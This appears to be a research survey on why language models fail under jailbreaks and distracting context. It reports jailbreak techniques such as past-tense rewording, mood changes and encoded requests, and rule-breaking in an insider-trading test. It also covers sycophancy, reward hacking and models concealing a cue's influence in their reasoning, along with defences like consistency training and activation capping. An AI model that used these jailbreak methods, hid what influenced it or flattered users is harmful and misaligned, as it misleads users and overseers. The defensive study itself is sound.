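| Llama 2 7B | 92.6% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89.3% | 8.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 13.1% |

An earlier method, which trains a model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening, reduced the success rate on Llama 2 only to 59.4%. Scores on four short tests of general ability changed little. The trained models still usually refused the harmful requests when asked directly, without logit manipulation, although the refusal rate for Llama 3.2 3B fell from 95.8% to 85.6%.

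The training method mattered a great deal. Rachidy and colleagues used contrastive preference optimisation, which compares the two answers and also trains the model directly to produce the safe one. With a related method that lacks this direct training, the attack still succeeded 72.6% of the time on Llama 3.2 3B.

These results are encouraging for models with exposed logits, but the attack in the test forced an opening very similar to those used in training. An attacker who manipulates the answer later or in another way might do better, and one who has the model's parameters can also try to undo the training. Deflection can also mislead legitimate users, who may mistake the response for help and not realize that it answers a different question. With a refusal, they would at least know that the model won't help.

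## Is a given failure an attack or poor generalisation?

Suppose a product page says "a kettle for people who notice kettles", and a shopping assistant starts recommending that kettle more often than its price and reviews justify. The seller may have written the phrase to sway the assistant, or may just have liked how it sounded. Either way, the assistant is giving weight to words that carry no information about the kettle. A generalisation failure is wrong behaviour on an ordinary input because training did not teach the intended rule broadly enough. The same event can be both a generalisation failure and an attack, because what the sender intended is a separate question from why the model failed.

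*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), an older classification, sorts failures mainly by intent. A failure is intentional if an adversary tries to subvert the system, and unintentional if the system produces an unsafe outcome by itself. This helps establish who is responsible, but it doesn't show whether better training would have prevented the failure.

Failures without an attacker can be serious. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a computer for a user. In one case, the user wanted an account with limited privileges, and the agent enabled password logins for the whole system. Software repeatedly reworded harmless instructions, keeping them harmless and realistic, to find versions that led an agent to do something unsafe. With Claude Haiku 4.5, this worked for up to 72.5% of the starting scenarios in one group of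 tasks. Since the software searched for these wordings, the figure does not measure how often ordinary users would cause such failures.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why models answer requests they were trained to refuse. One is competing objectives. A model learns to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and some inputs bring these aims into conflict. For example, if a prompt tells the model to avoid the phrases that refusals normally contain, it is harder for the model to both follow that instruction and refuse.

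Failures can also come from mismatched generalisation, where a model's initial training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training does. The model can then understand some requests that it never learned to refuse. GPT-4 could read a common text encoding and sometimes answered encoded requests that it refused in plain English. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read the encoding, so this weakness appeared only in the more capable model.

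Wei and colleagues used control prompts to test the first explanation on 32 harmful requests. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to seven (22%) when told to begin with an enthusiastic opening and to two (6%) when told to begin with a neutral greeting, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence from restricting the wording of refusals is stronger, because the restrictions worked on 25% of the requests and the reversed instructions worked on none.

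Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation can both explain the same failure, because an unusual instruction can conflict with a refusal and also fall outside the safety training. More varied training examples should reduce mismatched generalisation, but Wei and colleagues argue that competing objectives come from the training goals themselves and will persist with larger models and more data.

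### Refusals and the past tense

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) provides a clear example of mismatched generalisation. The researchers rewrote 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, making up to 20 attempts for each. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests and to 88% of the rewritten ones, counting a request if any attempt worked. With a single attempt, the rate was still 57%.

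One objection is that asking about the past changes the question, and a historian may deserve an answer. The judge model was supposed to count only harmful answers, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The figure was 88% with that judge but 65% and 73% with two others, so we can be more confident that the effect exists than about how large it is.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which means that they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. They paired past-tense versions of 50 requests with refusals, mixed these with ordinary conversations, and tested the model on the other 50 requests. They also measured how often it wrongly refused harmless requests on similar topics:

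| Share of refusals in the added training data | Harmful past-tense requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The repair also worked on requests that the model had not seen in this training, which suggests that missing examples caused much of the failure. However, the repaired model refused 22% of harmless requests. These were borderline cases, so ordinary users would see fewer wrong refusals, but refusing that many legitimate questions on sensitive topics makes a model much less useful. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expected more training data to improve this trade-off.

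Later models had the same weakness. OpenAI's first reasoning models did little better, and o1-preview gave harmful answers to 78% of the past-tense requests. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in English and Hausa. An automated judge rated 40.0% of answers safe for present-tense requests, 15.6% for the past tense and 57.2% for the future tense. The present-tense figure is surprisingly low, perhaps because the requests were milder than those in the 2024 study or the judge was stricter. The absolute rates are therefore hard to interpret, but the drop from present to past was large and appeared in all three models.

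In 2024, rewriting requests in the future tense also made most models less safe, as one would expect if any unfamiliar form weakened refusals. In the later test, it made them safer, which is harder to explain by unfamiliarity alone. Models may also treat questions about the past as less harmful. Answers about the future may also be vaguer, which would make a judge more likely to rate them safe.

### Commands and other kinds of sentence

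The problem extends beyond tense. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) put 100 harmful requests into eight grammatical forms and tried each up to ten times on 16 open models. Every model was less safe with some other form than with a direct command, and the worst form for each model raised the share of successful requests by 15 to 71 percentage points.

To find out why, the researchers looked for a component of Gemma 2 2B's activations that responds to commands. Amplifying it made the model refuse every harmful request that it had answered in the other forms. Amplifying random components did this only 18% of the time. The researchers chose a strength that pushed the model towards refusal, so the experiment shows that this component can cause refusals, but not how much it normally contributes to them.

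The likely source is the training data. In the three public collections that Klerings and colleagues examined, 59% to 87% of the user prompts ended in a command, depending on the collection and the stage of training. The researchers tested this explanation by training the Llama 3.1 8B base model with different safety examples:

| Form of the test request | Safety examples all commands | Safety examples in varied forms |
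|---|---|---|
| Command | 0% | 23% |
| Worst form after training on commands | 85% | 8% |

The figures are the shares of harmful requests that succeeded at least once in ten tries. Klerings and colleagues say the worst case fell from 85% to 8%, but that compares the same form of request before and after training. After the varied training, commands became the worst form, so the true worst case fell from 85% to 23%. The researchers suggest that this happened partly because fewer of the safety examples were commands. The varied training made the model much safer overall, but less safe for commands, the most ordinary kind of request.

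### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

Grammar can also mislead a model about the subject of a question. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set built so that each type of fact had only one sentence pattern, meaning a sequence of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. For example, all the facts about which country a place is in shared one pattern, while those about a work's genre shared another.

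The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 models of three sizes on this set, then changed the test sentences in several ways. They also tried each fact with a pattern from another subject. These are the accuracies for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters:

| Change to the sentence | Pattern from the same subject | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
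| Words with the opposite meaning | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Different sentence structure, same meaning | 84% | 50% |

Accuracy stayed high when the words had the opposite meaning, but it fell sharply when the pattern came from another subject. This suggests that the model had learned to use the pattern as a cue. It still relied partly on the words, because random words reduced accuracy to 13%. Zewe's press article, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, reports that models often answered correctly even when the question was nonsense. That fits the opposite-meaning result much better than the random-word result.

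The experiment's design may also exaggerate the effect. The sentences stated only that two things were related, to avoid hints about the subject, so in training the pattern was a useful clue to which relation was meant. Once the researchers swapped the pattern, several answers could have been reasonable, so part of the drop may reflect ambiguity.

The tests on existing models are weaker evidence. Shaib and colleagues counted a pattern as belonging to a subject if the model answered correctly with it, then checked whether accuracy was higher for those patterns. A model that has already answered correctly with a pattern will probably do so again when a few words are replaced with synonyms, whatever it learned about grammar. They also acknowledge they don't know whether GPT-4o and Llama 4 were trained on the relevant data.

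Adding an instruction from an unrelated reasoning task reduced OLMo 2 7B's refusal rate from 40% to 2.5%. When synonyms replaced the instruction's words but the grammatical pattern stayed the same, the rate fell only to 35.7%. The exact words therefore mattered much more than the grammar. The instruction also told the model to do something else, so competing objectives could explain some of the effect.

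### A published test that misleads

Sometimes a model fails on a well-known test prompt but handles other versions of the same problem. Scheurer and colleagues published one such test in 2024, in which a model under pressure has an opportunity for insider trading. In January 2026, researchers reported results from running the original and 200 rewordings 100 times each. Llama 3.3 broke the rule in more than 85% of runs with the original, but in only 1% with much shorter versions. Claude Sonnet 4 did not break it in any version.

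Rewordings of similar length also raised the failure rate, so the failure was not limited to the exact published text. One possible cause is that the models had seen the test, or discussions of it, in training. If those texts described a model breaking the rule, the prompt could have cued the models to continue the story in the same way. But the researchers could not establish the cause, and shorter versions may simply have put less pressure on the model.

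A narrow trigger can arise without an attacker. A model's score on a single public prompt can also be a poor guide to how it behaves on the underlying problem.

### Checking the score first

It helps to check that the model really failed before looking for a cause. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring. They gave seven models twelve versions of the instructions for each of six benchmarks. On one science test, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under a standard automatic method, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The automatic method had been marking correct answers as wrong, and the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when a language model instead judged whether each answer matched the correct one.

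This is a serious objection to claims based on average scores, but a model's average can stay the same when the wording changes if it gains as many correct answers as it loses. When human annotators marked 50 questions from each benchmark, all twelve versions led to the same verdict on only 73% of questions, and on only 52% of the graduate-level science questions.

Hua and colleagues studied accuracy rather than refusals, so their results don't directly explain the tense findings. Model judges also make mistakes, such as accepting the empty answers that Zhao and colleagues tested. The safest approach is to have people read a sample of the answers for each wording.

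### Five diagnostic tests

Once the failure is confirmed, five tests can help identify its cause and the sender's intent:

| Test | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the failure survive paraphrasing? | Training probably left a broad gap | The trigger is narrow, perhaps an optimised prompt or a familiar test |
| Does it survive replacing the suspect words with neutral text of equal length? | Extra text, or the request itself, causes it | Those words matter |
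| Would ordinary users trigger it often? | Accidents may explain the reported cases | Many similar cases need another explanation |
| Does a repair spread to similar inputs? | Missing examples were probably a cause | The model learned only the repaired cases, or its objectives conflict |
| Does the account show repeated small changes to the same text? | Someone was probably experimenting | An accident and a one-off attack both remain possible |

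The first four tests concern the model or the likelihood of an accident, and only the account's history gives direct evidence about what a particular sender was trying to do. None of the tests is conclusive. For example, a safety tester and an attacker can leave the same history, and an attacker can spread attempts over many accounts. If the text came from a web page, the relevant history is the page author's, because the user who received the bad answer may be the victim.

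A fix needs testing on inputs that differ in more than topic. In Wei and colleagues' study, Claude v1.3 refused all 32 harmful requests when they were put in a role-play format, and evidence suggests that its developers had trained it against such requests. But each request succeeded with at least one other method. The model also refused a harmless request in the role-play format, which suggests that it had learned to refuse based on the format as well as the harmful content.

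### Estimating how often accidents happen

A developer can estimate the rate of a common failure by running a sample of realistic messages, but this doesn't work well for rare failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulations of real use lose resolution as events become rare. Yet a failure that occurs once in a million messages will happen about a thousand times in a service that handles a billion.

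*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by measuring how close each test input comes to causing a failure. It uses the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer to that input shows the unwanted behaviour. An input with a probability of 0.1% will usually look safe in a test, but the probability gives more information than a simple pass.

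The method looks at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of inputs increases. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one input in $n$ reaches or exceeds. The forecast assumes that, for large $n$:

$-\ln Q(n) = C n^{-k}$

The researchers estimate $C$ and $k$ from the ten inputs with the highest probabilities. Suppose that one input in 100 has a probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.1%. Then $-\ln Q$ falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. If it falls by the same factor for each further tenfold increase, the forecast is:

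| One input in | $-\ln Q$ | Elicitation probability of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 5.4% |

The same curve can also be read in the other direction to estimate what share of inputs would cause the failure at least 5% of the time.

In their misuse tests, the researchers used 900 inputs to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and the forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. The method assumes that the test inputs are representative and that users don't adapt to the model. Attackers do adapt, so the forecast is better suited to estimating accidents than attacks, and this diagnosis needs an estimate of accidents.

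However, even ordinary use may contain rare kinds of input that the test set lacks. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that an answer began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. The paper did not test forecasts of how many inputs would cause the failure, which are more useful here, but missing kinds of input could affect those forecasts too.

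If the forecast implies one accidental failure per 100,000 messages and the service handles a million messages a week, the developer should expect about ten accidental failures a week. If there are 14, accidents are an adequate explanation. Even 40 would be weak evidence of an attack, because the forecast could easily be wrong by a factor of four. A thousand would be much harder to explain as accidents, although a change in the users or the model could still be responsible. Tracking embeddings across the service can help to distinguish between these causes.

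Sometimes the difficulty is measuring the probability for a single input. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with just 500 samples. The researchers use activation steering to create a less safe version of the model, sample its answers, and then correct for the change:

$p = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim q}\left[B(o)\,\frac{p(o)}{q(o)}\right]$

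Here $p(o)$ and $q(o)$ are the probabilities of answer $o$ under the original and altered models, and $B(o)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. If 20% of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of those is 2,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is 0.2 / 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Computing the estimate requires access to the model's activations and probabilities.

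### The kettle example

The five tests can give a fairly complete diagnosis of the kettle case, shown here with invented numbers. The assistant recommends the kettle in 15 of 20 runs when the kettle's page contains the phrase.

1. **Paraphrase.** The marketplace tries ten other empty compliments. The assistant recommends the kettle in 12 to 16 of 20 runs with each, so the exact wording isn't special.
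2. **Neutral text.** A sentence of equal length about the colour of the box reduces this to 4 of 20, the same as with no added sentence. Length doesn't explain the effect.
3. **Ordinary frequency.** Similar compliments appear on 300 of 10,000 randomly chosen product pages, and they raise recommendations there too. Many sellers are therefore triggering the failure, probably without knowing it.
4. **Repair.** The developer trains the assistant on examples in which empty praise for lamps and shoes makes no difference. The kettle's rate falls to 5 of 20, although no training example mentioned kettles. The assistant still takes account of useful claims, such as how much water the kettle holds.
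5. **Account history.** The seller changed the phrase 30 times in one afternoon and asked the assistant to recommend a kettle after each change.

The first four results point to a generalisation failure, and the fifth suggests this seller was deliberately exploiting it. The seller's experiments were probably unnecessary, since almost any compliment would have worked. If the account had shown a single edit made months before the assistant existed, the first four results would still point to a generalisation failure, but there would be no reason to suspect the seller.

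### Choosing a response

If a model fails broadly on ordinary inputs, the developer should retrain it with varied examples or use a related method such as consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way with and without irrelevant text. A filter is a poor long-term solution because it would have to flag many harmless inputs, including 3% of all product pages in the kettle example. Retraining can cause other problems, so the developer should check for wrong refusals, lost accuracy and new failures on the most common kinds of request.

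A filter makes more sense for a narrow trigger, especially a machine-generated string that ordinary users would never write. It can also limit the damage from a broad failure while retraining is under way. For harmful requests, Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that checking the model's output may be easier than anticipating every possible input. Checking the output wouldn't help with the kettle, because the recommendation looks harmless however the model arrived at it.

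Evidence that a user intended an attack justifies investigating the account and perhaps restricting it. The developer still needs to fix the model, since another seller can write a similar phrase. When intent is unclear, the developer can usually fix the model first, because the fix works regardless of who sent the input, and accusing an innocent user does harm that a better model won't undo.

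## What makes a model harder to shift?

Developers can make priming less effective by training the model, adjusting its activations as it runs, or changing what its context contains. Any of these methods can overcorrect, because a model that has learned to ignore irrelevant text may also ignore text it needs.

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, describe a maths problem that asks how many pieces of candy Mary has. It includes the irrelevant sentence "Max has 1000 more books than Mary". Llama 2 put the 1,000 into its equation and answered 328 instead of 25. But if the problem had said that Mary has 40 books and asked how many Max has, the same sentence would have been needed to get the answer, 1,040. A model trained to skip such sentences would therefore fail the second problem, even though the training would help it solve the first.

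### Training on pairs of prompts

Consistency training uses pairs of prompts, one clean and one with an added cue. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions of it at Google DeepMind. The output-based version, called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), has three steps:

1. The model answers the clean prompt.
2. The developer adds a cue, such as a user's preference for a wrong answer or a role-play script around a harmful request.
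3. The developer trains the model to give its answer from step 1 to the altered prompt.

The model supplies the ideal answers, so nobody has to write them, but the developer has to check that the model behaves well on the clean prompts. For the jailbreak training, the researchers kept only requests that the model refused in clean form and answered in altered form, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

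The activation-based version (ACT) trains the model's internal calculations instead of its words. It minimises the average of

$\lVert h_{t,l}(\text{altered}) - h^{0}_{t,l}(\text{clean}) \rVert^2$

where $h_{t,l}$ is the list of activations at token $t$ and layer $l$, and $h^0$ comes from the model before training. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because matching every position made the training unstable.

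These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first two rows describe models trained against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, and the others describe models trained against jailbreaks:

| Measure | Original | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the user's wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Correct answers without a suggestion | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Jailbreaks that succeeded, ClearHarm test | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
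| Jailbreaks that succeeded, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Gemini was already fairly resistant to wrong suggestions. Gemma 3 4B had more room to improve. It originally avoided 62.1% of them, which rose to 74.0% with BCT and 73.3% with ACT. The two versions are therefore about equally good against sycophancy, but BCT is much better against jailbreaks.

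BCT made Gemini refuse many more harmless requests. If a million requests included 100 jailbreaks and 10,000 harmless requests that look harmful, then at the ClearHarm and WildJailbreak rates, BCT would prevent about 65 harmful answers and cause about 2,500 wrong refusals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 65 answers would do.

The drop in harmless requests answered was smaller for another model, Gemma 3 27B. BCT cut successful ClearHarm jailbreaks on it from 76.4% to 11.0%, while the share of harmless requests the model answered stayed at 93.0% on XSTest and fell from 97.1% to 89.4% on WildJailbreak. The researchers also left out the examples of harmless requests that developers normally mix into safety training, and some milder settings for Gemini caused fewer refusals, so a developer could probably get a better trade-off than the table suggests. The harmless test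 sets contain only 86 and 105 requests, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

These tests recorded whether the model refused, but not how good its answers were. They would miss a model that answers politely but overlooks a detail, which is the danger in the books example. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned to ignore too much.

### Hidden influence and entrenched faults

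BCT trains the model to reproduce its whole answer to the clean prompt, including any written reasoning. The clean prompt has no cue, so that reasoning can't mention one, and the model may learn to stop mentioning the cue without learning to ignore it. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. When the models' answers still moved towards the cue after BCT, the models mentioned it much less often than before.

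Chance could explain part of this drop in mentions of the cue. If training removes most of the switches that the cue causes, a larger share of the remaining switches are random, and the model would not be expected to mention the cue in those. But on cue types that GPT-OSS-20B had not seen in training, BCT reduced the mentions while leaving the average rate of switching about the same, so the better explanation there is that the model hides the cue's influence.

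The researchers' alternative, rate matching, rewards the model only for how often it chooses the suggested answer. For each question, the model writes 128 responses with the cue and 128 without it. If $p$ is the share of responses with the cue that choose the suggested answer, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the share without the cue, each response with the cue earns the reward

$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p)$

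where $T$ is 1 if that response chooses the suggested answer and 0 otherwise. If the shares are 40% and 5%, choosing the suggested answer earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other answer earns +0.14. The reasoning can say anything.

On unfamiliar cues, rate matching reduced switching about as much as BCT in Llama and more than BCT in GPT-OSS-20B, without significantly reducing mentions of the cue. It did reduce GPT-OSS-20B's mentions of the one cue type used in training. Rate matching needed only 64 questions, while BCT needed 2,048, but it takes much more computation because it uses 256 responses to each question. The extra computation seems worthwhile for a developer who relies on a model's written reasoning to find primes.

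Both versions of consistency training also assume that the clean answer is good. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to have particular faults and then applied seven consistency methods. BCT and ACT reduced the rate of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) by 48.5 and 55.2 percentage points. But in models that were already sycophantic, they raised sycophancy by 10.0 and 18.8 points, though the increase was consistent across runs only for ACT.

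This is consistent with the DeepMind results. Irpan and colleagues' models usually gave independent answers to clean prompts, so training them to copy those answers spread good behaviour. Africa and Mani's models often gave sycophantic answers even to clean prompts, so the training spread sycophancy. Similarly, a shopping assistant that already favours one brand even when the page contains no flattery would learn to favour it more consistently, so the developer has to fix that preference before this training.

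### Holding the model near its usual character

Long conversations can change a model's manner as well as its answers. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that measures how close it is to its usual character as a helpful assistant. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role. A judge model removed answers that didn't fit the role. The researchers then averaged the activations for each role and for the models' ordinary answers, and took the difference:

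$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$

This direction is the Assistant Axis. The researchers used a separate statistical method to find the main direction in which the roles differ, and it closely matches the Assistant Axis, so the axis isn't merely a product of the subtraction.

In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when they helped with code or writing. They moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message predicted a model's position well, explaining 53% to 77% of the variation, but predicted the change from the previous turn poorly (about 10%). Much of the movement is therefore a response to what the user has just written. In one conversation, practical questions brought a model back to its usual character after a role-play jailbreak.

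Activation capping stops the model from moving too far. At each chosen layer, software applies this rule to the activations $h$:

$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$

Here $\langle h, v \rangle$ measures the position along the axis, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is 5. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds $2v$ and moves the position up to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

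The researchers capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. This reduced harmful answers to 1,100 role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, arithmetic and emotional intelligence. Such jailbreaks had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without a cap, so a 60% reduction would still leave success rates of roughly 26% to 35%. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, so the results are probably slightly better than they would be on new ones.

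They then replayed several conversations that had gone badly. In one, Llama had encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. With the cap, Llama recognised them as signs of serious distress. These replays are too few to estimate how often the cap would help, but they do cover harm that develops without a jailbreak.

None of the four ability tests measured creative role-play, where a cap seems most likely to do damage. A novelist who asks for a ghost's monologue wants the model to leave its usual character. The best threshold was close to the average position of ordinary assistant answers, so the cap probably alters many of those too. The cap would do little about most of the primes in earlier sections, because an assistant can recommend the wrong kettle while staying in character. Lu and colleagues did not test frontier or reasoning models.

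### Does drift level off?

If drift kept growing, any defence that merely slowed it would eventually fail. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it settles at a stable level instead. They gave a test model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, the same conversation and defined drift at turn $t$ as the KL divergence between their predictions for the next tokens:

$D_t = D_{KL}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)$

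where $q_t$ comes from the test model and $p_t$ from the reference. Their model of how drift changes is:

$D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$

The function $g$ is the systematic tendency to drift or recover, $\eta_t$ is random variation, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. To estimate $g$, the researchers fitted a straight line, $a + bD_t$, to the change from each turn to the next. The fitted change is zero at $D^* = -a/b$, which they call the equilibrium.

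For Llama 3.1 8B, $a$ was 29.2 and $b$ was −1.43, so the equilibrium was about 20.4. The line predicts that a drift of 15 will rise by 7.7 and a drift of 25 will fall by 6.6. The researchers interpret the negative slope as a restoring force.

But random variation alone would also produce a negative slope. If drift at each turn were an independent draw around a fixed average, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the slope would be −1. The slopes without reminders ranged from −0.96 to −1.43, so the fit doesn't show that anything pulls the model back. It better supports the simpler finding that drift did not keep growing in these short conversations. Drift that has stopped growing can still be a problem, because the model may be wrong by the same amount at every turn.

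### Reminders

Dongre and colleagues also restated the goal at turns 4 and 7 while models played customers of a shop or an airline. Average divergence fell by 6% to 12%, and a judge model's ratings of how well the answers fitted the goal rose from around 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. But in the separate equilibrium fits, reminders raised the estimated level for Llama 3.1 70B from 14.8 to 15.7. Divergence from GPT-4.1 includes harmless differences in style, so the ratings are probably more useful.

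Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. They had the models play students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, and measured how quickly the symptoms faded from the role. A two-sentence reminder reduced the rate of drift by 22% to 27%, and repeating the full description of the role reduced it by 35% to 38%. Intervening only after drift appeared was no better than intervening on a fixed schedule.

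The most effective method was an instruction about the particular behaviours that had changed, which achieved a reduction of 87%. A second model wrote the instruction from the student's scores on each of 18 symptoms. The researchers used the same scores to measure the result, so the instruction was partly tailored to the test. The method still seems promising, because a reminder that names the problem gives the model more specific information than one that tells it to remember its role.

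In real coding sessions, a single reminder had a large effect. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 sessions for *ContextEcho* and asked models unrelated questions at various points, such as which programming language they liked best. In a new conversation, a model might reply that it has no preferences, but after a long session it might choose Python. In one representative session, 17 of 23 models moved at least 0.30 points further from their usual manner, on a scale from 0 to 3, than they did after meaningless text of equal length. A reminder exchange of about 78 tokens brought nearly all of them back.

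The reminder told the model that it has no preferences, which is close to giving it the expected answer. It restored compliance with output formats no better than a placebo that didn't mention the model's identity, so any recent, clear instruction may work. The size of the original drift is also uncertain. Judge models disagreed about it across the full set of sessions, and two of them together found no clear drift. Among models from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted strongly and GPT-6 hardly at all.

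A reminder leaves the prime in the context. A reminder that names the thing to avoid may also fail in the same way as an instruction not to mention koalas, so restating the task is probably safer than listing distractions.

### Rewriting the context

Removing the prime is more thorough. In System 2 Attention, a model first rewrites the prompt to keep only relevant, unbiased text, then answers from the rewritten version. Weston and Sukhbaatar tested this on Llama 2 70B. On factual questions with users' opinions added, the method raised accuracy from 62.8% to 80.3%, close to the 82.0% the model reached when the questions contained no opinions. On maths problems with irrelevant sentences on the same topic, the method raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%.

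Rewriting the prompt requires an extra round of generation and also removes useful hints. When the user suggested the correct answer, the original prompt gave better results than a prompt with no suggestion, and rewriting removed that advantage. This tradeoff is reasonable if users' guesses are often wrong, but not if the user is an expert.

Another weakness of rewriting is that the rewriter also reads the prime. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes a system that summarises what the user wants, checks the assistant's earlier work against that summary, and rebuilds the conversation when it finds a problem. In tests where a user revealed a task piece by piece, letting the summariser see the assistant's earlier messages made the final answers worse than no intervention on two of three tasks. Telling the summariser to rely only on the user's requirements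 didn't close the gap, so the researchers removed the assistant's messages from its input.

With that change, accuracy on coding tasks rose from 15.8% to 64.4%. The researchers had selected difficult cases, so the gain on ordinary tasks would probably be smaller. The system can remove the assistant's mistakes, but it treats everything the user writes as reliable, so a stray remark in a user's message could pass straight into the summary.

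Shortening the context is riskier in work that depends on software tools. In a customer-service test, a model completed none of the tasks when all the assistant's messages were deleted, because those messages held the results of earlier actions. The rebuilding system avoided that failure, but no version of it did better than keeping the full conversation. *Protocol-Preserving Context Trimming for Agentic Workflows* (2026) similarly reports that keeping only recent, relevant or summarised text saved slightly more space than a method designed to protect operational details, but led to fewer completed tasks. Identifiers, permissions and unresolved constraints take up little room, and losing one can make the next action invalid.

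### Starting a fresh context

Starting a new conversation removes the prime completely, unless someone copies it over. The user also loses the rest of the context and has to supply the necessary facts again, which takes much more work after a day-long coding session than after a question about dinner.

Coding tools often replace a long history with a summary to save space, but this appears to offer little of the same benefit. Ding and colleagues measured models before and after 169 such replacements and found an average change of only 0.03 points on their scale. When a model continued the same task, it filled in the details of its next tool call more accurately with the real session in its context than with an unrelated one, so a reset makes more sense at the end of a task than in the middle.

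If a reset is necessary mid-task, a short list of facts from original sources, such as the user's request and the current files, seems safer than a summary of the conversation, because a summary may preserve the model's mistaken conclusions.

### Checking that useful context still works

A developer can't separate primes from useful text just by measuring how far each shifts the output. *Entropic Context Shaping* (2026) gives the example of two passages about the location of the 2021 Super Bowl, one correctly naming Tampa and the other wrongly naming Glendale. Both strongly change the model's prediction, so a defence that only minimised change would suppress the correction along with the error.

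Stored facts about users make this harder, because the same fact may be relevant to one request and irrelevant to the next. A user's vegetarianism should affect a recipe but not advice about a pension. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) found that personal details in a model's memory changed its reasoning on open-ended questions by 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations. Further training reduced the effect in the small and medium-sized models tested but did not eliminate it, and the loss of ability and helpfulness varied by model.

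A fair test of any defence therefore needs both problems in which the model should ignore a detail and problems in which it should use it. Suppose that training raises the share of candy problems in which a model rightly ignores Max's books from 80% to 95%, but lowers the share of book problems in which it rightly uses them from 99% to 85%. With equal numbers of each, the share handled correctly rises only from 89.5% to 90%. On a test with only candy problems, the training would look like a clear success. The two goals don't always conflict, since Zhao and colleagues' repaired judge rejected empty answers and also agreed with human graders more often.

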